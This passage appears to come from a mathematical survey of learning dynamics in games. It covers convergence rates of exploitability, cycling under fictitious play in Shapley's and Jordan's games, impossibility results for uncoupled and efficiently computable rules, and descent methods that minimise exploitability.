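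Li and Huang study a version that divides the regrets by their own size, so that the step size adjusts automatically. They prove that its current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is exponential if the limiting step size is small enough. They could measure the limit in 184 of their 216 random games, and all 184 met this condition. There, the squared length of the regret vector grows in each round by an amount proportional to φ². The algorithm already computes this length, so it can be used to measure progress with almost no extra work when exploitability takes a lot of computation. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, a similar quantity tracked φ closely between occasional exact checks, and reduced the number of best-response computations by factors of 126 and 64.

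Rates in the table are for current play unless marked otherwise. As before, s is the time of a continuous rule that revises current play, and t is either the elapsed time of a rule that uses a record or the number of rounds. R is the range of the penalty, and c is a positive constant that depends on the game.

| Rule | Quantity that falls | Class of games | Rate for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | φ | monotone | e^(−s) |
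| Fictitious play, continuous | φ of the record | monotone | 1/t for average play |
| Replicator, continuous | none for current play; regret stays bounded | zero-sum networks | 1/t for average play; current play cycles |
| Smoothed best response, fixed ε | regularised gap φ_ε | monotone | e^(−s), down to at most εR |
| Smoothed best response, ε shrinking to 0 | φ_ε + εR | monotone | tends to 0 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash, continuous | V, half the squared positive excess payoffs | monotone | N/s |
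| The same, in rounds with noise σ | expected V | two-player zero-sum | t^(−1/3), down to order √σ |
| Anchored gradient, exact payoffs | bound on the residual G | monotone, concave payoffs | 1/t |
| Anchored gradient, one noisy sample per round | bound on the expected residual | monotone, concave payoffs | t^(−1/4) |
| Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader | Bregman divergence from equilibrium | regular harmonic games | e^(−ct) |
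| Self-scaling regret matching | distance from equilibrium, near the limit | two-player zero-sum, unique equilibrium, small limiting step | e^(−ct) |

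## Games in which exploitability does not fall to zero

Under the best-response dynamic, dφ/ds = −φ + Q, so exploitability φ does not fall to zero if the interaction term Q keeps adding back what the players' own steps remove. When play settles into a closed loop, φ returns to the same value after every circuit, so the average of Q over the circuit must equal the average of φ. We can compute these loops exactly for several small games.

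### Shapley's and Jordan's cycles

In Shapley's 1964 game, described above, player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to stay one action behind player 1. If they start at (top, left), player 2 switches to right, then player 1 to bottom, player 2 to middle, player 1 to middle, player 2 to left, and player 1 back to top.

These six combinations repeat forever. Each run lasts g times as long as the one before, where g³ = g² + 1, or g ≈ 1.47. When a run ends, it always makes up about 32% of all play so far, and the record keeps moving round a hexagon of constant size. In matching pennies, each run lasts only as long as the one before, so a single run matters less and less to the record.

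During a run, every strategy moves straight towards a fixed action, so its velocity shrinks like w = e^(−s), with s counted from the last switch. Q contains two velocities and shrinks like w². Integrating the derivative gives

φ = w[φ_0 + Q_0(1 − w)],

where φ_0 and Q_0 are the values at the start of the run. The run ends at w = 1/g, and φ must then be φ_0 again, so Q_0 = gφ_0. The ratio of Q to φ therefore falls from g to 1/g during each run. Exploitability first rises, to (g + 1)²/(4g) times φ_0, and then returns to φ_0.

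Jordan's 1993 game has three players in a circle. Each earns 1 if their coin differs from the next player's and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. Player 1's payoff depends on player 2's coin, but player 2's payoff doesn't depend on player 1's, so the payoff terms in Q don't cancel as they do in the zero-sum triangle. Under fictitious play, the players take turns switching sides, and the ratio of each run between switches to the one before approaches the golden ratio, about 1.62. Because the runs keep growing at this rate, the players' average strategies keep cycling and exploitability does not fall to zero.

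| Game | Growth of runs, g | φ at each switch | Highest φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's game | 1.47 | 0.277 | 0.287 |
| Jordan's game | 1.62 | 0.382 | 0.405 |
| Rock-paper-scissors in one population, 1 for a win and −2 for a loss | 2 | 0.286 | 0.321 |

Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that polygons of this kind attract best-response paths in all three types of game. They also showed that the time averages of the replicator dynamic approach the same polygons. Not every path approaches a polygon, since if the three players in Jordan's game start with the same mixture, their mixtures stay identical and reach the equilibrium.

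*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) proposes the time average of the polygon as a prediction of play in games whose mixed equilibria are unstable in this way. This average need not be an equilibrium.

### Three players in conflict

The cyclic conflict network of Ewerhart and Valkanova, in which no rescaling of payoffs makes all three edges zero-sum, also has a cycle that we can follow in exact fractions. Each of the three players chooses low effort L or high effort H, and r_i is player i's probability of H. The payoffs give H the following advantage over L:

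−r_{i+1}/2 + r_{i−1}/4.

The only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0), where nobody makes high effort. Suppose the record is (2/7, 4/7, 1/7). Player 1 prefers L by 1/4, and the other two are indifferent. Let players 1 and 2 choose L and player 3 choose H. After ln 2 units of s, the first two probabilities have halved and the third has risen to 4/7, so the record is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). This is the starting point with the players' roles rotated. Two more such moves take the record through (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) and back to (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), completing a triangle.

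On each leg, w falls from 1 to 1/2 and exploitability is φ = 3w/14 − w²/7. Exploitability is 1/14 at the corners and peaks at 9/112 when w = 3/4. It moves between these two values forever. Q starts each leg at 1/7, which is twice φ, and ends it at 1/28, which is half of φ.

The cycle depends on how ties are broken. Player 3 is indifferent throughout the first leg, because r_1 and r_2 shrink in proportion, which keeps r_2 = 2r_1. If player 3 chose L, all three players would be choosing L, and play would go straight to (0, 0, 0). Play also goes straight to (0, 0, 0) from (0.28, 0.55, 0.15), which is close to the first corner, because all three players strictly prefer L there.

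The outcome differs for starting points on the other side of the tie, such as (0.28, 0.60, 0.14), where player 3 strictly prefers H. Near the next corner, players 1 and 3 both choose H for a short time. This reduces the excess of r_2 over 2r_1 to zero and leaves r_3 above 2r_2 by about a quarter of the old excess. The deviation keeps shrinking on later legs, so the path approaches the triangle instead of the equilibrium. Exploitability therefore does not fall to zero even from some starting points where ties play no part, although it does from others nearby.

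Ewerhart and Valkanova show that fictitious play can also cycle in networks of weighted potential games. It converges if the network has no closed loop or if every edge is an exact potential game.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a large class of learning rules converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player's change in strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They include best-response learning, the replicator dynamic and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule.

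The proof can use Jordan's game, in which each of three players plays against the next, and player 3 plays against player 1. Let player i get a_i for showing heads against tails, 1 for showing tails against heads, and 0 otherwise, with every a_i close to 1. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 shows heads with probability a_1/(1 + a_1), so each player's payoffs determine the next player's equilibrium strategy. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends only on a_3, which player 1 cannot use under an uncoupled rule.

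Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in all these games.

1. Start with every a_i = 1, and change only a_3 so that the equilibrium becomes (y, 1/2, 1/2) for some y near 1/2. The rule must rest there, so player 1 stands still.
2. Player 1's payoffs are the same as in the original game. Player 1 must therefore also stand still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2.
3. Near the original equilibrium, a small change in player 1's strategy thus has no effect on player 1's own velocity. The same argument covers the other two players, so the matrix of partial derivatives of the velocities has only zeros on its diagonal.
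4. The diagonal of a matrix adds up to the sum of its eigenvalues. For small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part, and their sum would then be negative. The sum is zero, so the rule does not converge.

The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic, that velocities are a smooth function of current strategies, and that convergence near the equilibrium is exponential. It doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover the best-response dynamic, whose velocities jump at ties, but the hexagon in Jordan's game shows that this dynamic can also fail to converge to equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player example in which players choose points in a disc and, near the centre, each player's best response is twice as far out as the other's point.

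Convergence in zero-sum and potential games does not contradict the theorem because, as Hart and Mas-Colell remark, a player who knows that a game belongs to one of these classes knows something about the others' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

Randomness and memory also change the result. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell construct uncoupled rules that combine random experiments with memory of past play. If a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, remembering the last two periods is enough for play to reach such an equilibrium with probability one. These rules search for an equilibrium without guaranteeing that φ falls steadily along the way.

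### Rules that forecast

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies learning rules in which each player keeps track of auxiliary variables as well as the current strategies. These variables may hold a forecast or a summary of past payoffs. Suppose a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all their actions, and the game satisfies a regularity condition that holds for almost all games. Then some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium if play starts close enough to it.

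Jordan's game shows why forecasts help. Close to the equilibrium, the replicator dynamic is approximately dm_i/dt = −m_{i+1}/2, with m_i again the probability of heads minus that of tails. Its eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, so small deviations spiral outwards. If the players instead respond to payoffs extrapolated k units of time ahead along their current trend, each eigenvalue λ becomes λ/(1 − kλ). All three real parts are negative once k exceeds 1, so small deviations die out. The trend in a player's payoffs depends on how the other players' strategies are changing, and so on the others' payoffs. A rule based only on current strategies lacks this information.

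No single forecasting rule works in every game, however. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of network games, with different graphs, in which any rule that is locally stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. For some equilibria, local stability requires auxiliary variables that are themselves unstable, meaning they would not settle if payoffs stopped changing.

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, examine this restriction for replicator rules that add a filtered version of past payoffs to the usual running total of payoffs. Suppose that, near an equilibrium, some shift in the population's strategy raises the relative payoff of shifting further the same way, as when more people choose heads in a coordination game. The corresponding eigenvalue λ is then real and positive. A deviation that grows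 like e^(σt) is possible if λG(σ) = 1, where G(σ) = 1/σ + g(σ) and g describes the filter. If the filter is stable and has no instantaneous response, G is very large when σ is near zero and tends to zero as σ grows, so some positive σ always solves the equation. The equilibrium is therefore unstable under every such filter.

Filters can also destabilise the equilibrium in games where simple learning works. For any filter that can amplify oscillations at some frequency (which engineers call non-passive), Abdelraouf and colleagues construct a strictly monotone game in which this happens. They find that one modified rule has a stable resting point in every game with smooth payoffs, but this point is only an approximate equilibrium, as with smoothed best responses.

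### Rules that know the whole game

If the learning rule may use every player's payoffs, a simple way to make it converge is to compute an equilibrium and move every strategy straight towards it. The distance to that equilibrium falls along every path, but exploitability does not necessarily fall along the way.

No continuous rule can make φ fall along every path in a game with two or more isolated equilibria, such as the coordination game, which has three. A rule is continuous if its paths depend continuously on where they start. If φ always fell, each equilibrium would attract every path that started near it, because φ is zero there and positive everywhere else nearby. Every profile would lead to exactly one equilibrium, and the profiles leading to each would form an open set. But the set of all profiles is connected, so it can't be split into two or more non-overlapping open sets.

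A 2023 theorem by Milionis, Papadimitriou and co-authors gives a two-player game with three actions each and a continuum of equilibria. No continuous dynamic for this game can meet all three of these requirements: every path converges to an equilibrium, every equilibrium is a resting point, and a Lyapunov function falls along all other paths and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Exploitability is always constant on these sets, since it is zero at every equilibrium. Unlike Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, this result doesn't require the rule to be uncoupled.

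Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. The second is the requirement on the Lyapunov function. Without it, moving straight to a chosen equilibrium works in every game. For non-degenerate games, they also construct a rule under which different regions of the strategy space lead to different equilibria.

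Biggar and colleagues then ask whether players could compute such rules efficiently. The rule of moving straight to an equilibrium cannot be computed efficiently unless P = PPAD. The direction of movement at any profile defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and they show that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. An efficient way to compute the direction would therefore give an efficient way to find equilibria of all two-player games. Computing their second rule efficiently would give a fast randomized test of whether a game has only one equilibrium, which would imply NP = RP. Most researchers doubt both equalities.

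A more general theorem covers any rule whose steps and Lyapunov function are both easy to compute. If such a rule reached an equilibrium in every two-player game, PPAD would equal CLS, so local search could find equilibria. Exploitability φ is easy to compute from a payoff table, so the theorem applies to any efficient step-by-step rule that would lower φ at every profile outside equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a convergent rule with efficiently computable steps would imply P = PPAD, without any assumption about the Lyapunov function. This is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps may still need exponentially many of them. They show that, if P ≠ PPAD, one natural approach fails, which is to evaluate the rule at polynomially many profiles and read off an equilibrium. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny Brown–von Neumann–Nash step, which the algorithm making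 the queries could have computed itself, and later extend these answers to a rule that converges.

### Minimising exploitability directly

We can minimise φ directly instead of letting the players learn. This works well in zero-sum networks and all other monotone games with finitely many players and actions, because φ is convex in these games and so has no local minimum above zero.

Outside this class, φ can have local minima that are not equilibria, even in a very simple game.

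| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bottom is always better for the row player, and right is then better for the column player, so bottom–right is the only equilibrium. Let x be the probability of bottom and y that of right. Then

φ = (1 − x)(1 + y) + 2x(1 − y) = 1 + x + y − 3xy.

At top–left φ is 1, and any small change in x or y raises it. If the row player moves towards bottom, their gain shrinks at rate 1, but the column player's gain from switching to right grows at rate 2. Gradient descent on φ ends at top–left from every start with x + y below 2/3. Best-response learning from top–left goes straight to the equilibrium, and φ rises to 4/3 before falling to zero.

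Minimising the largest gain instead of the sum doesn't avoid the problem. From top–left, descent then moves to x = 1/3 and y = 0, where both players can gain 2/3, and no small change lowers both gains. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the remaining gain is 1/3. This is close to 0.3393, the best worst-case guarantee that *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) cites for two-player games on that scale. A descent method by Tsaknakis and Spirakis always finds a profile where no player can gain more than 0.3393.

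### Tests with more than two players

Wang and colleagues minimise the sum of the players' gains from deviating, for any number of players. They represent each strategy by unrestricted numbers, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, so every step yields a valid strategy. Their theorem guarantees convergence at a rate of 1/T over T steps, but only to a local minimum and only if the payoffs are convex functions of all strategies together. Most games fail this condition because their payoffs contain products of the players' probabilities, which are not convex. The proof also assumes that the slope of the summed gains changes gradually, but it jumps wherever a best response changes.

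Wang and colleagues drew random games with two to six players and ten actions each, 100 for each number of players, and ran each method for 1,000 steps. On average, their descent method left players the least to gain by deviating. With two players, it was about level with the method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis, which handles only two-player games. Regret matching did badly in most cases. In GAMUT, a collection of standard types of game, the descent method gave the best results for nine types with three to five players, including congestion and majority-voting games. Fictitious play was also fairly accurate in most types, though it has no guarantee there.

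Ganzfried applies the idea to sequential games with hidden information. His method, projected exploitability descent, steps downhill on the sum of the gains and then moves to the nearest valid strategies. The simplified poker game mentioned earlier is three-player Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and there is a single round of betting. Exact solvers can handle the version with a four-card deck. One of them took 1.1 seconds, but it failed to solve the five-card version in eight hours.

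With five cards and 20,000 steps, minimising the sum of the players' gains reduced the largest gain to 0.0016. Minimising the largest gain directly reduced it only to 0.0236, almost 15 times as high. Minimising the maximum takes only one player's gain into account at each step, rather than all of them.

Descent improved almost steadily, whereas fictitious play oscillated. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a version of regret matching for sequential games, did very well for a few hundred steps and then got worse. With six cards, both of the other methods beat descent throughout. The best results came from 1,000 rounds of fictitious play followed by descent from the best profile found, which brought both the largest gain and the sum well below 0.0001. Descent is smooth partly because its step size shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.0003 over the run. It would also settle at a local minimum that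 is not an equilibrium, so the evidence of success is the small final values rather than the smoothness.

Other methods replace φ with conditions that are easier to solve. *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (Gemp, 2024) adds a bonus for mixing, so that every equilibrium of the modified game uses all actions and solves a system of polynomial equations. Linear algebra can find all the solutions, which avoids the problem of local minima. If each player has K actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player at an exact solution can gain at most τK ln K by deviating in the original game, where τ sets the form of the bonus. For two actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.14. A smaller τ gives greater accuracy, but the equations have degree (N − 1)/τ for N players, which is already 20 for three players at τ = 0.1. With two players and τ = 1, the equations are linear and quick to solve,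 but the bound for two actions is 1.39, and no player can gain more than 1.

*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) studies players who choose unrestricted numbers and minimise costs f_i. It assumes that each player's gain from deviating is at most a fixed multiple of the squared slope of f_i in that player's own choice. Under this condition, any profile where all these slopes are zero is an equilibrium, even if the costs are not convex. When players take gradient steps one at a time, the speed of convergence still depends on the game. In the paper's experiment, convergence was exponential with costs x_1² + x_2² and (x_1 + x_2)², but slower in another two-player game that meets the condition. Mixed strategies in finite games don't meet it, because a linear cost has a constant slope and no minimum over unrestricted numbers.
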